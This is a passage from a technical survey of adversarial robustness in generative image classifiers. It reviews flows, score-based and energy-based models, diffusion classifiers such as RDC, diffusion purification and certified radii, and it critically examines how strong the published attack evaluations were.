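One response to the label problem was to make the trade-off adjustable. *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* (2020) reports flows that nearly matched the accuracy of standard networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues, 2020) scaled the method to ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and images of 224 by 224 pixels. Their network resembles ResNet-50, a standard discriminative network, but every step is invertible, which roughly doubles the computation.

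The training loss is $\mathcal L_X+\beta\mathcal L_Y$. The first term fits the images to a mixture of Gaussians in the output space, one per class, without using the labels. The second is a classification loss computed from the same Gaussians. Raising $\beta$ gives classification more weight relative to density estimation.

| $\beta$ | Bits per dimension | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (density only) | 2.59 | – |
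| 1 | 4.34 | 67.3% |
| 2 | 6.14 | 71.7% |
| 4 | 8.72 | 73.7% |
| 32 | 22.68 | 76.2% |
| ∞ (labels only) | 47.01 | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50 | – | 77.4% |

Gaining accuracy worsens the likelihood much more here than on CIFAR-10. Moving from $\beta=0$ to $\beta=1$ adds 1.75 bits for each of 150,528 pixel values, or about 263,000 bits per image, while the label carries at most 10 bits. A uniform distribution over all possible images needs 8 bits per dimension. From $\beta=4$ upwards, the model needs more than that to describe photographs, so it is hard to call it a density model in more than name.

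Mackowiak and colleagues attacked these networks with the targeted Carlini–Wagner attack. They combined three levels of confidence in the wrong class with three weights on a penalty for being detected, one of them zero. In the standard attack, fooling the generative classifiers took roughly twice the $L_2$ perturbation that fooling ResNet-50 did. Evading the detector as well took even larger perturbations, and the detector still caught some attacks at the heaviest penalty.

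A factor of two over an undefended network is a real but modest gain, and Mackowiak and colleagues conclude that the immunity reported on MNIST does not carry over. They did not compare against an adversarially trained network. All nine settings also use the same gradient-based attack, which missed nearly all the undetected errors in the CIFAR-10 flows.

*Reject Illegal Inputs with Generative Classifier Derived from Any Discriminative Classifier* (Wang, 2020) models logits instead of pixels. The method passes the ten logits of a trained CIFAR-10 classifier through a small encoder and fits a Gaussian to each class. It keeps nearly all of the original accuracy, about 95%, and rejects inputs that are improbable under the predicted class. Under PGD with $L_\infty$ budgets of 4/255 to 8/255, the rejection rate rose with the size of the perturbation. But Wang describes no attack on the rejection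 rule. Such an attack would only have to match an input's ten logits to those of a clean image from another class, even if the input itself were not a plausible image. This is close to how Tramèr and colleagues defeated deep Bayes.

### Score-based classifiers

A much better density model put the prediction from the interpolation experiments to the test. Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021), in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, used a model that learns to reverse a process which gradually turns images into noise. At each noise level, a network estimates the score, the gradient of the log density with respect to the image. Following the process without its random part gives a continuous version of a normalizing flow, with the likelihood

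$$\log p(x\mid y)=\log p_T(x_T)+\int_0^T\nabla\!\cdot\tilde f_\theta(x_t,t,y)\,dt,$$

where $x_t$ is the image at time $t$, $\tilde f_\theta$ is the direction in which it moves, and $p_T$ is a Gaussian. The integral plays the part of the determinant in an ordinary flow. To classify an image, the model computes this likelihood under each of the ten labels. Training a separate model for each class, as ABS does, had proved unstable and led to overfitting, since each model saw only a tenth of the data. Zimmermann and colleagues instead trained one network that takes the label as an input.

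The score-based classifier labelled 95.04% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 95.42% for a comparable discriminative network, with a negative log-likelihood of 3.11 bits per dimension. The flows of Fetaya and colleagues reached 84.0% at 3.53. High accuracy and a good likelihood are therefore compatible, even though the label still contributes only a tiny part of the negative log-likelihood. The likelihood alone does not explain the accuracy, because the unweighted PixelCNN++ had a slightly better likelihood, 3.05, and got only a quarter of the labels right. How the network uses the label seems to matter as well. In PixelCNN++ the label only selected among the components of each pixel's distribution, while in the score-based classifier it enters the network at every noise level.

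The interpolation problem also disappeared. Across 500 pairs of images, blends had a lower likelihood on average than the photographs they combined, as they should.

Zimmermann and colleagues then attacked the classifier with PGD, at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and at an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. One forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes on a GPU, so they used only 216 images. They checked their gradients against numerical estimates. Accuracy fell to 0% under both norms, while the most robust discriminative network of the time kept 67% under one and 82% under the other.

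None of the 216 images was still classified correctly after the attack, so the true robust accuracy is very unlikely to exceed 2%. Unlike most results on robustness, this one cannot be an artefact of a weak attack.

The result also weakens the explanation based on interpolations. If flows were vulnerable because they assign high likelihoods to blended photographs, a model without that flaw should have been harder to fool, and this one was not. Background variation may still explain why likelihoods go wrong on photographs.

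Zimmermann and colleagues offer two other explanations for the success on MNIST. One is that the likelihood of ABS depends directly on Euclidean distance, which is a useful measure of similarity between digits but a poor one between photographs. The other, which Chen and colleagues hypothesized in 2020, is that a robust generative classifier needs a hidden code with few dimensions. ABS encodes each digit in eight numbers, while flows and score-based models keep as many dimensions as the image has, so an attacker can adjust thousands of them. Both explanations fit the results, but ABS differs from the later models in so many respects that the existing experiments cannot distinguish between them.

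### A joint energy from a softmax network

Energy-based models did better under attack. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, noticed that any softmax classifier already contains the ingredients of one. Let $f_y(x)$ be the network's logit for class $y$. One can define

$$p_\theta(x,y)=\frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z(\theta)},\qquad p_\theta(x)=\frac{\sum_y e^{f_y(x)}}{Z(\theta)}.$$

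The joint energy-based model (JEM) uses a classifier's logits $f_y(x)$ to define the energy of an image with a label as $-f_y(x)$ and the energy of the image alone as $E_\theta(x)=-\log\sum_y e^{f_y(x)}$. Dividing the joint density of image and label by the density of the image cancels the normalizing constant $Z$ and gives the usual softmax, so the predictions do not change. Training on labels alone does not determine the overall level of the logits, and JEM uses that level to represent the density of the image.

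For example, suppose a two-class classifier assigns one image logits of 5 and 1 and another logits of 15 and 11. Both images get a probability of 98.2% for the first class, so an ordinary classifier's prediction is the same for both. Under the joint energy, the second image is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable as the first.

Training maximises $\log p_\theta(y\mid x)+\log p_\theta(x)$. The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second needs the unknown $Z$, but its gradient does not:

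$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)=\mathbb E_{x'\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x')\big]-\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x).$$

Each update lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images drawn from the model. To draw these, Grathwohl and colleagues start with an image from a store of 10,000 earlier samples, or occasionally with noise. They then adjust the image over 20 steps to lower its energy, adding a little noise at each step.

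JEM classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.6% for the same network without the density term. Accuracy fell to 30.1% when the network was trained on $\log p(x\mid y)$ instead. According to the JEM paper, each class has its own unknown normalising constant under that objective, so the model cannot be used to compute $p(y\mid x)$. JEM's objective was preferred because its classification term does not depend on the sampler, which gives only a biased estimate of the density gradient.

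This makes it debatable whether JEM is a generative classifier. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) counts it as one because JEM models the joint distribution. Mackowiak and colleagues class it as a hybrid because it learns to predict labels discriminatively and does not model the class-conditional likelihoods directly.

At test time, JEM can refine an image before classifying it by running a few steps of the sampler from the input, in the hope of moving an altered image back to a nearby region of high density. Grathwohl and colleagues tested zero, one and ten steps on 300 images against white-box PGD with 40 iterations and 20 random restarts, under $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. The attacker could differentiate through the refinement and average over five of its random runs. Even without refinement, JEM was considerably more robust than the ordinary network, and more steps made it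 more robust. It was still less robust than adversarially trained networks at many perturbation sizes, but those networks had been trained against the norm used to attack them, while the same JEM was tested under both norms.

Two gradient-free attacks, including the Boundary Attack, did worse than PGD. Grathwohl and colleagues took this as a sign that the gradients were informative. The check is useful, but deep Bayes had passed a similar one before an attack with a better loss defeated it. The version with ten refinement steps is the hardest to judge, because they compared five random runs with ten only for the version with one step.

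The models also regularly diverged during training and had to be restarted with new settings. Within a class, the generated images with the highest learned density all had white backgrounds and centred objects. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) describes later versions that stabilise the sampler or replace it with a trained generator, and notes that researchers have tested such models almost exclusively on images.

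### Adversarial training inside a generative model

JEM's robustness may come from how it is trained rather than from its density as such. Grathwohl and colleagues point out that their training closely resembles adversarial training. Both methods use gradients to construct inputs that strongly activate some output of the network, then change the weights to reduce that activation. Conversely, adversarially trained classifiers can generate recognisable images. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) combined JEM's training with adversarial training, and the combination matched the gradients of the data's log density better than standard training, adversarial training or JEM did.

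Yin (2022), in *Generative Robust Classification*, built a classifier that relies on adversarial training from the start. It consists of ten networks, one for each CIFAR-10 class. Network $k$ learns to tell clean images of class $k$ from adversarially altered images of the other classes, by maximising

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim p_k}\big[\log\sigma(d_k(x))\big]+\mathbb E_{x\sim p_{\setminus k}}\Big[\min_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\varepsilon}\log\big(1-\sigma(d_k(x'))\big)\Big],$$

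where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $d_k$ is the network's output and $p_{\setminus k}$ is the distribution of the other nine classes. Yin treats $d_k(x)$ as the log density of class $k$, up to a constant, and predicts the class with the highest value. The unknown constants could have biased the comparison between classes, but fitting them to the data changed the clean accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points.

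Earlier work had shown that PGD on the usual classification loss is a weak attack on this kind of model. Yin therefore used a stronger attack, which maximises the output of each wrong class in turn and keeps the most successful result. Yin compared the model with an adversarially trained softmax network that had a similar total number of parameters.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 |
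|---|---|---|
| Ten class densities | 88.12% | 72.27% |
| Softmax network | 90.83% | 70.17% |

The generative classifier was 2.7 points less accurate than the comparison model on clean images but 2.1 points more accurate under attack, although it was trained with perturbations of only 0.3 and the comparison model with 0.5. Its advantage under attack grew with larger perturbations. Images that Yin generated from it also resembled the training data more closely.

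These figures are encouraging but probably somewhat too high, because Yin used the test set to decide when to stop training. The two-point gap is also small compared with the differences that better attacks have made for other generative classifiers. The density interpretation is loose too, because without the perturbations, the ideal $d_k$ would be the log ratio of the density of class $k$ to that of the other classes, which is the quantity a discriminative classifier estimates. The experiment shows that adversarial training works about as well in this form as in the usual one, but it gives little reason to attribute the robustness to density modelling.

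*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) states that JEMs are still less robust than adversarially trained networks, which it attributes to adversarial training narrowing the energy gap between clean and attacked images. Its method, EB-JDAT, models clean images, adversarial images and labels jointly. During training, it searches for adversarial images with high energy, then adjusts the network to lower their energy towards that of clean images. In effect, this trains the density model to treat attacked images as likely, whereas a likelihood-based detector needs them to be unlikely.

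Discriminative networks still lead RobustBench's public CIFAR-10 ranking. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) evaluates four defences from that list, including the top-ranked one. All four are wide residual networks, the basic architecture that Grathwohl and colleagues turned into an energy-based model.

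## Attack experiments on classifiers built from diffusion and other large image generators

The score-based classifier of 2021 labelled 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but none under attack. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reported 75.67% robust accuracy for a closely related model, more than any adversarially trained network in its comparison. This model scores each class by a denoising error instead of an exact likelihood, and it adjusts every image before classifying it. If the figure is right, it is the best evidence so far that a generative classifier of photographs can be robust. The figure is in doubt mainly because the attacks could not fully differentiate through the adjustment step.

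### The diffusion classifier step by step

A diffusion model trained with labels takes a noisy image, a noise level and a class, and predicts the noise. Such a model can classify an image $x$ as follows:

1. Draw Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and mix it into the image at level $t$, which gives $x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sigma_t\epsilon$. At higher levels, $\alpha_t$ is smaller relative to $\sigma_t^2$ and less of the image survives.
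2. Run the network on $x_t$ once for each class $y$, and record the squared difference between the predicted noise and $\epsilon$.
3. Repeat this at many noise levels and average the errors for each class, with a weight $w_t$ for each level.
4. Take a softmax of the negative averages.

In symbols,

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{-L_y}}{\sum_c e^{-L_c}},\qquad L_y=\mathbb E_{t,\epsilon}\Big[w_t\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\epsilon\big\|_2^2\Big].$$

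The right label should help the network tell image from noise. Since $-L_y$ is the ELBO up to a constant, the formula agrees with Bayes' rule for equally common classes if the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood is the same for every class.

Suppose there are three classes and three noise levels with weights 3, 2 and 1. The errors below are invented.

| Class | Low noise (weight 3) | Medium noise (weight 2) | High noise (weight 1) | Average $L_y$ | Probability |
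|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 20.0 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 30.0 | 63% |
| Dog | 20.4 | 12.6 | 6.0 | 30.8 | 28% |
| Ship | 21.0 | 13.0 | 7.0 | 32.0 | 9% |

For the cat, the average is $(3\times20+2\times12+1\times6)/3=30$. At high noise the labels "cat" and "dog" do equally well, because little more than the picture's rough layout remains. The cat wins by only 0.8 out of about 30. An attacker who raises the cat's average by 0.5 and lowers the dog's by 0.5 changes the prediction to "dog", with a probability of 50%.

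The margins are so thin that the averages have to be precise, so Chen and colleagues use every noise level instead of a few, with one noise sample at each. Drawing more samples per level improved neither accuracy nor robustness. Using far fewer levels hardly changed clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy considerably, so high clean accuracy does not show that the estimate is precise enough.

A classifier built from an existing diffusion model of CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 93.55%. Under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks that RobustBench also uses, its robust accuracy was 35.94% at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and 76.95% at an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. These figures are among the more trustworthy for generative classifiers of photographs because an attacker can differentiate directly through this plain version of the classifier.

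The plain diffusion classifier keeps a third of its accuracy, while the score-based one kept none. The reason is not obvious, but one plausible explanation is that the diffusion classifier averages its score over many noisy copies of the image, and the noise masks part of a small perturbation. The score-based likelihood is instead computed along a single noise-free path that starts at the attacked image.

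### Moving the image before classifying it

Chen and colleagues found that the diffusion loss on attacked images was much larger for their trained network than for an idealised one. They concluded that the attacks push images to places where the network estimates the density badly or the ELBO is loose. Lowering the loss under the correct class would help, but the classifier doesn't know the correct class. They therefore adjust the image to lower the loss of the model without a label:

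$$\min_{\hat x}\ \mathbb E_{t,\epsilon}\Big[w_t\big\|\epsilon_\theta(\hat x_t,t)-\epsilon\big\|_2^2\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\hat x-x\|_\infty\le\eta.$$

The Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC) has two stages. The first, likelihood maximisation, adjusts the image in five gradient steps with momentum, each computed from a single random noise level and noise sample. The diffusion classifier then labels the adjusted image.

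The limit $\eta$ keeps the image from drifting into another class. In trials on 100 test images, robust accuracy rose and then fell as $\eta$ grew, and Chen and colleagues chose 8/255. This equals the attacker's $L_\infty$ budget in the main test, so the adjustment could in principle undo any perturbation in that test. They kept the same setting for the other threats.

Running the network separately for every class is slow, so Chen and colleagues changed its last layer to predict the noise for all ten classes in a single pass, a design they call multi-head diffusion. When they trained it with the usual diffusion loss, the predictions for different classes were almost identical and accuracy was only 60%. With an ordinary classification loss, test accuracy rose to 82.48%, but robust accuracy was 0% and the images the network generated looked like noise. They succeeded by training the new network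 to copy the original model's noise prediction for every class.

Replacing the training objective with a classification loss, while keeping the same network and decision rule, removed all robustness. The diffusion classifier's robustness must therefore come from learning to denoise, since the decision rule alone provides none.

The multi-head network cut the time per image on one GPU from 9.86 to 1.43 seconds. An adversarially trained network takes 0.01 seconds. $L_\infty$ robust accuracy fell from 80.07% to 75.67% with the multi-head network, though Chen and colleagues describe robustness as intact.

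### Results on CIFAR-10

Because the attacks require a lot of computation, Chen and colleagues evaluated on 512 randomly chosen test images. They used three threats. The third, a spatial attack called StAdv, moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. Perceptual adversarial training, in the third row, is a variant designed to defend against several threats at once.

| Classifier | Clean | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | $L_2$, 0.5 | Spatial |
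|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, $L_\infty$ | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| Adversarial training, $L_2$ | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% | 5.08% |
| Perceptual adversarial training | 75.59% | 47.07% | 64.06% | 39.65% |
| Score-based classifier | 95.04% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HybViT | 95.90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| JEM | 92.90% | 8.20% | 26.37% | 0.05% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
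| Likelihood maximisation, ordinary network | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% | 87.50% |
| RDC | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |

HybViT trains one network to denoise and classify, but it predicts with an ordinary classification output. Its results therefore show only that learning a density alongside a classifier does not protect the classifier from attacks.

Under $L_\infty$ attacks, RDC beats adversarial training by 4.77 points, or about 24 of the 512 images. The 95% margin of error on RDC's own figure is about ±3.7 points at this sample size. RDC also makes more mistakes on clean images, and it loses to the network trained against $L_2$ attacks when tested under $L_2$.

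Chen and colleagues also claim a gain of more than 30 points against threats that a defence was not trained on. The gain is the difference between averages over all three columns, 82.38% for RDC and 50.26% for the best competitor, perceptual adversarial training. Most of it comes from the spatial attack. Averaged over $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ alone, RDC leads the best adversarially trained network by 8.5 points, 78.85% to 70.32%. That is still a real advantage for a single model trained without any attacks, and it resembles what ABS achieved on digits.

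The spatial results look odd because the plain diffusion classifier has exactly the same accuracy with and without the attack, although it loses more than half its accuracy under the $L_\infty$ attack. The classifier may be insensitive to small shifts of pixels, or the spatial attack may not be working.

On CIFAR-100, RDC kept 53.12% accuracy at the same $L_\infty$ budget, compared with 42.67% for the best adversarially trained network. This larger lead was measured on only 128 images.

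### Where the attacks stopped

Likelihood maximisation adjusts the image by gradient descent, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives of a large network. This takes so much memory that Chen and colleagues could compute exact gradients only for a version with one adjustment step. For the full five-step version, they used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced for steps without a usable derivative. The attack runs the real adjustment when it computes the prediction, but computes the gradient as if the adjustment had left the image unchanged.

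With one step, RDC's robust accuracy was 69.92% under BPDA and 69.53% with exact gradients. Chen and colleagues infer that BPDA is strong enough to test RDC in general, but five steps could distort the gradient more than one does. The one-step version is also slightly less robust than the adversarially trained network, which kept 70.90% accuracy on the same images. RDC therefore outperforms adversarial training only in its five-step version, which was not attacked with exact gradients.

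The other checks are reassuring about some kinds of gradient masking:

- RDC's gradients hardly vary from one random draw to the next, with a cosine similarity of about 98%, and they are as large as those of adversarially trained networks.
- Averaging the attack over one, five or ten draws gave the same 68.75% on a sample of 64 images.
- An attack that also lowered the unconditional diffusion loss, so that likelihood maximisation would have less to correct, left 77.54% and was thus weaker than BPDA.
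- The score-matching attack that Tramèr and colleagues had used on deep Bayes left 90.04%, slightly more than the clean accuracy.

The first two checks make noisy or vanishing gradients an unlikely explanation, but they do not rule out gradients that consistently point in a poor direction, the error that BPDA can introduce. Chen and colleagues point out that the last check, matching the scores of a clean image, is harder than it needs to be because RDC has no detector to evade. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that better attacks would also fail.

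Later work on other defences adds to the concern. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that BPDA works well against blurring and JPEG compression, which barely change an image, but much less well against diffusion models that purify images, because these substantially change even clean inputs. RDC's adjustment can change a pixel by at most 8/255, so the finding probably applies only partly to RDC. *CLIPure* (2025) describes a closer parallel, a defence that also runs an optimisation loop before its classifier. An evaluation of that defence did not propagate second-order gradients through the loop, which hid how vulnerable it was. A black-box attack might have exposed the problem by outperforming the white-box one.

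In one ablation, Chen and colleagues applied likelihood maximisation to an ordinary network in two ways. Robust accuracy was 2.34% when each step averaged over all noise levels and 71.68% when each step used one random level, although both versions move the image in the same direction on average. Chen and colleagues say that they accounted for the randomness by averaging over 100 draws, and argue that the randomness smooths the classifier's decision surface. The random version may instead mainly be harder to attack. The choice between the two versions matters less for RDC, which, without the multi-head shortcut, had 73.24% robust accuracy with full averaging and 80.07% with random levels.

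No independent re-evaluation of RDC appears to have been published by October 2026. This matters because Deep Bayes also looked robust until outsiders designed an attack for it. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) reports 79.52% under $L_\infty$ AutoAttack for a diffusion classifier built from Stable Diffusion 2.0, a large text-to-image model, without further training. The paper tests the classifier it proposes, not RDC, so its result neither confirms nor refutes the RDC figure.

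### An optimal classifier that has seen the test images

Chen and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem about the best possible diffusion classifier. Take a finite set $D$ of labelled images, and let $D_y$ be those of class $y$. If a noisy image $x_t$ came from the stored image $x_i$, the noise must have been $(x_t-\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_i)/\sigma_t$. The prediction with the lowest squared error averages these values over all stored images of the class, with weights $s_i$ equal to the probability that $x_t$ came from each one. Subtracting the true noise and simplifying gives the logit

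$$f_y(x)=-\mathbb E_{t,\epsilon}\Big[\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}\,\Big\|\sum_{x_i\in D_y}s_i\,(x-x_i)\Big\|_2^2\Big].$$

At low noise, nearly all the weight falls on the stored image closest to $x$, so the norm is the distance to the nearest neighbour in the class. At high noise, the weights are almost equal, and the norm is the distance to the class average. The factor $\alpha_t/\sigma_t^2$ emphasises low noise, so the optimal diffusion classifier is a soft version of nearest-neighbour classification.

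Under AutoAttack, this classifier kept 100% accuracy at both the $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ budgets. Chen and colleagues take this to confirm that accurate density estimation makes classification robust. But they define the optimal model as the one with the lowest loss on the training and test sets together, so the stored images include the test images with their correct labels.

A clean test image is then at distance zero from its own stored copy. An $L_\infty$ attack of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image an $L_2$ distance of at most 1.74. If, for example, the nearest image of any other class were 8 units away, the attacked image would still be at least 6.26 from that image and at most 1.74 from its own copy. Any nearest-neighbour rule that had stored the test images and their labels would pass the same robustness test.

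The optimal rule would classify new photographs by comparing their raw pixels with the training images, which is a poor way to recognise objects. A network that reached this optimum would have memorised its training data, and a density concentrated at those images does not accurately describe photographs in general. The 100% figure is therefore weak evidence of what a better diffusion model would achieve. As in Richardson and Weiss's examples, the exact density of real images could still give a fragile classifier.

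### Purifying images for an ordinary classifier

Diffusion models can also defend a discriminative classifier without replacing it, through an approach called purification. The best-known method, DiffPure, adds a moderate amount of noise to an image, uses the diffusion model to remove it, and passes the result to the classifier. This is meant to remove the adversarial perturbation along with the noise.

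The original evaluation of DiffPure used approximate gradients because the full chain of denoising steps did not fit in memory. Chen and colleagues computed exact gradients by storing only some intermediate results and recalculating the rest. They ran PGD for 200 steps and averaged each gradient over ten random draws. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from the claimed 71.29% to 44.53% under $L_\infty$, and from 80.60% to 75.59% under $L_2$.

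Other evaluations also found diffusion purification less robust than first reported, though their estimates differ. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy to 55.96% and that of a similar method, GDMP, from 90.10% to 40.97%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 47% for diffusion purification under PGD with full gradients. *ADBM* (2024), which shares an author with the RDC paper, judged even the improved attacks on DiffPure insufficient and stressed the need for enough attack steps and random samples. If it took several rounds of attacks to measure DiffPure's robustness, a single round by RDC's own creators is probably not enough to measure RDC's.

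Chen and colleagues observed that an attack could not make the purifier turn an image into one of another class, but enough of the perturbation survived for the ordinary network after the purifier to misclassify the image. The response maps in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also suggest that perturbations survive purification, which rarely restored the original input and mostly weakened or redirected the perturbation.

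When Chen and colleagues replaced the ordinary network behind DiffPure with a diffusion classifier, robust accuracy rose from 53.52% to 69.92%. The purifier was the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that the generative decision rule itself improves robustness. The size of the gain is less certain, because the baseline of 53.52% is nine points higher than the 44.53% measured with exact gradients. This comparison therefore probably used a weaker attack, and 69.92% may also be too high.

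### Diffusion features under a trained head

The opposite experiment keeps the generative pretraining and drops the generative decision rule. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) froze diffusion models that had been trained without labels. They added a fixed amount of noise to each image, read out the activations of one block, and trained a small classifier, or head, on those activations. Training the head takes little compute, and no step uses adversarial examples.

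Yagoda and colleagues' most robust head on CIFAR-10 had 73% clean accuracy and 56% under AutoAttack. Another had 81% and 46%. Heads consisting of a single linear layer reached at most 5% under AutoAttack. Yagoda and colleagues acknowledge that adversarially trained networks are better on both measures and present their method as an alternative that needs little compute.

The head that kept 56% accuracy under AutoAttack kept only 44% under APGD, an improved version of PGD that is part of the AutoAttack suite. A suite of attacks should never do worse than one of its members, so AutoAttack was evidently not working properly here. The method draws fresh noise for every image, and an attack that doesn't account for this can easily fail. Huang and colleagues re-tested the 46% head with gradients averaged over the noise, and its robust accuracy fell to 17.3%.

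They also removed the randomness by fixing the noise and training a linear layer on the features. The resulting classifier withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network but was not competitive at the usual perturbation budget, so diffusion pretraining gives some robustness, but not much. The plain diffusion classifier's 35.94% is about twice the re-tested 17.3%, which again suggests that the generative decision rule matters. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different diffusion models and attacks.

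Diffusion features are more useful as a guide for adversarial training. Huang and colleagues added a term to standard adversarial training that rewards the classifier for producing internal features similar to those of a frozen diffusion model. The diffusion model is not needed after training. On CIFAR-10 with a million synthetic images, this raised robust accuracy from 63.35% to 64.09%. When the features came instead from a network with the same architecture that was trained to classify noisy images rather than denoise them, robust accuracy dropped to 62.62%. Learning from noisy inputs is therefore not enough, and the denoising objective itself seems to matter, as it did for the multi-head network. However, robust accuracy differed by only about 1.5 percentage points between the two kinds of features.

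### Adversarial training since 2024

Defenses that compete with RDC have also improved. Huang and colleagues combined adversarial training with synthetic images from a diffusion model and guidance from diffusion features. The results below are for AutoAttack under $L_\infty$.

| Dataset | Network | Budget | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 8/255 | 95.13% | 72.03% |
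| CIFAR-100 | Vision transformer | 8/255 | 69.95% | 37.43% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt | 4/255 | 76.30% | 56.42% |
| ImageNet | Vision transformer | 4/255 | 76.86% | 55.53% |

On CIFAR-10, the best of these networks is 3.6 points less accurate than RDC under attack and 5.3 points more accurate on clean images. Comparing figures from different test samples is risky, but the 512 images in the RDC study do not seem unusually easy. The strongest adversarially trained network in that study scored 70.90% on them, and Huang and colleagues list 70.69% for what appears to be the same network.

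RDC's remaining advantage is its robustness across attack types. At an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, the CIFAR-10 transformer in the table, which was trained against $L_\infty$ attacks, kept 73.68% accuracy, compared with 82.03% for RDC. Guidance from diffusion features narrows this gap slightly, since it improved $L_2$ robustness in every setting Huang and colleagues tested.

RDC's random steps and optimisation loop exclude it from the RobustBench ranking, so it has missed the scrutiny that ranked models receive.

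### ImageNet and the cost of scoring every class

Chen and colleagues tested RDC on 256 images from a version of ImageNet that groups some of its classes into nine broad categories, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255. RDC kept 58.40% accuracy, compared with 56.64% for the best adversarially trained network and 29.30% for DiffPure. The difference between RDC and the adversarially trained network is four or five images. The adversarially trained networks in this comparison date from 2022 or earlier. The newer adversarially trained networks in the table above reach almost the same robust accuracy at the same budget while choosing among 1,000 classes instead of nine.

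Computation is the main obstacle to a full test. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* measures this computation in billions of arithmetic operations per image on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Billions of operations |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, discriminative | 91.90% | 4.1 |
| Diffusion classifier, two stages | 90.30% | 415,056 |
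| Diffusion classifier, one-step generator | 50.30% | 296,861 |
| Autoregressive, basic | 83.30% | 14,105 |
| Autoregressive, improved | 89.32% | 4,649 |

The two-stage diffusion classifier saves computation by scoring all classes roughly and only the best five carefully, but it still needs about 100,000 times as much as ResNet-50 and is slightly less accurate. The one-step generator in the third row, a recent model designed to produce images quickly, has poor accuracy. The study attributes this to larger prediction errors, possibly because the model's training target is noisier.

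The autoregressive classifiers avoid averaging over noise levels. An encoder turns the image into a sequence of grids of discrete tokens, ordered from coarse to fine, and the model predicts each grid from the coarser ones. One pass per class gives an exact likelihood for the tokens. The improved version first uses only the coarse grids to narrow the candidate classes to ten, which saves most of the computation. It also averages the likelihood over a few slightly noisy copies of the encoded image, and its fine-tuning penalises high likelihoods under wrong labels. It requires 89 times less computation than the diffusion classifier, but still over 1,000 times more than ResNet-50.

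The study tests these classifiers on images that differ from the training data for ordinary reasons, but its main experiments include no norm-bounded attacks. It did find that adding a little random noise to the encoded image changed 69% of the tokens, although the decoded picture looked almost the same. This suggests that an attacker who chooses the perturbation could probably alter the likelihoods substantially. A standard gradient attack could fail even if the classifier is vulnerable, because the conversion to discrete tokens has no useful derivative.

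## Mathematical guarantees for trained generative classifiers

An attack can fail because the classifier is robust or because the attack is too weak, and the evidence on RDC does not establish which. A certificate removes this doubt by proving that no attack within a given radius can change the prediction, including attacks not yet invented.

A certificate covers only perturbations within its radius, which is measured in one norm, although it implies a weaker guarantee in others. It shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so certified accuracy should count only images that the classifier labels correctly. If a quantity in the proof is estimated by search or sampling, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate. This last problem affects all the certificates below to some degree.

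### A certified radius for ABS

ABS labels a digit by finding the image closest to it that each class's decoder can produce. Let $r$ be the distance from the input to the correct class's best reconstruction, and $d$ the distance to the nearest image from any other class's decoder. If ABS compared only distances, the earlier triangle-inequality argument would apply directly. A shift of size $e$ raises $r$ and lowers $d$ by at most $e$, so the prediction would hold as long as

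$$e<\frac{d-r}{2}.$$

With $d=6$ and $r=4$, the radius is 1. Any smaller shift leaves the correct class less than 5 away and every other class more than 5 away.

The scores also include a penalty for improbable codes. Let $K_y$ be the penalty on the correct class's code and $K_0$ the smallest possible penalty, which belongs to a code of all zeros. Schott and colleagues derive a lower bound on the correct class's score after the shift and an upper bound on every other score:

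$$\ell_y^*(x+\delta)\ge C-K_y-\frac{(r+e)^2}{2\sigma^2},\qquad \ell_c^*(x+\delta)\le C-K_0-\frac{(d-e)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Setting the two bounds equal and solving for $e$ gives

$$e=\frac{d-r}{2}-\frac{\sigma^2(K_y-K_0)}{d+r}.$$

The difference $K_y-K_0$ is half the squared length of the code, or about 4 for a typical code of eight numbers. If the pixel noise $\sigma$ were 0.5, the correction in the example would be $0.25\times4/10=0.1$, and the radius would fall from 1 to 0.9.

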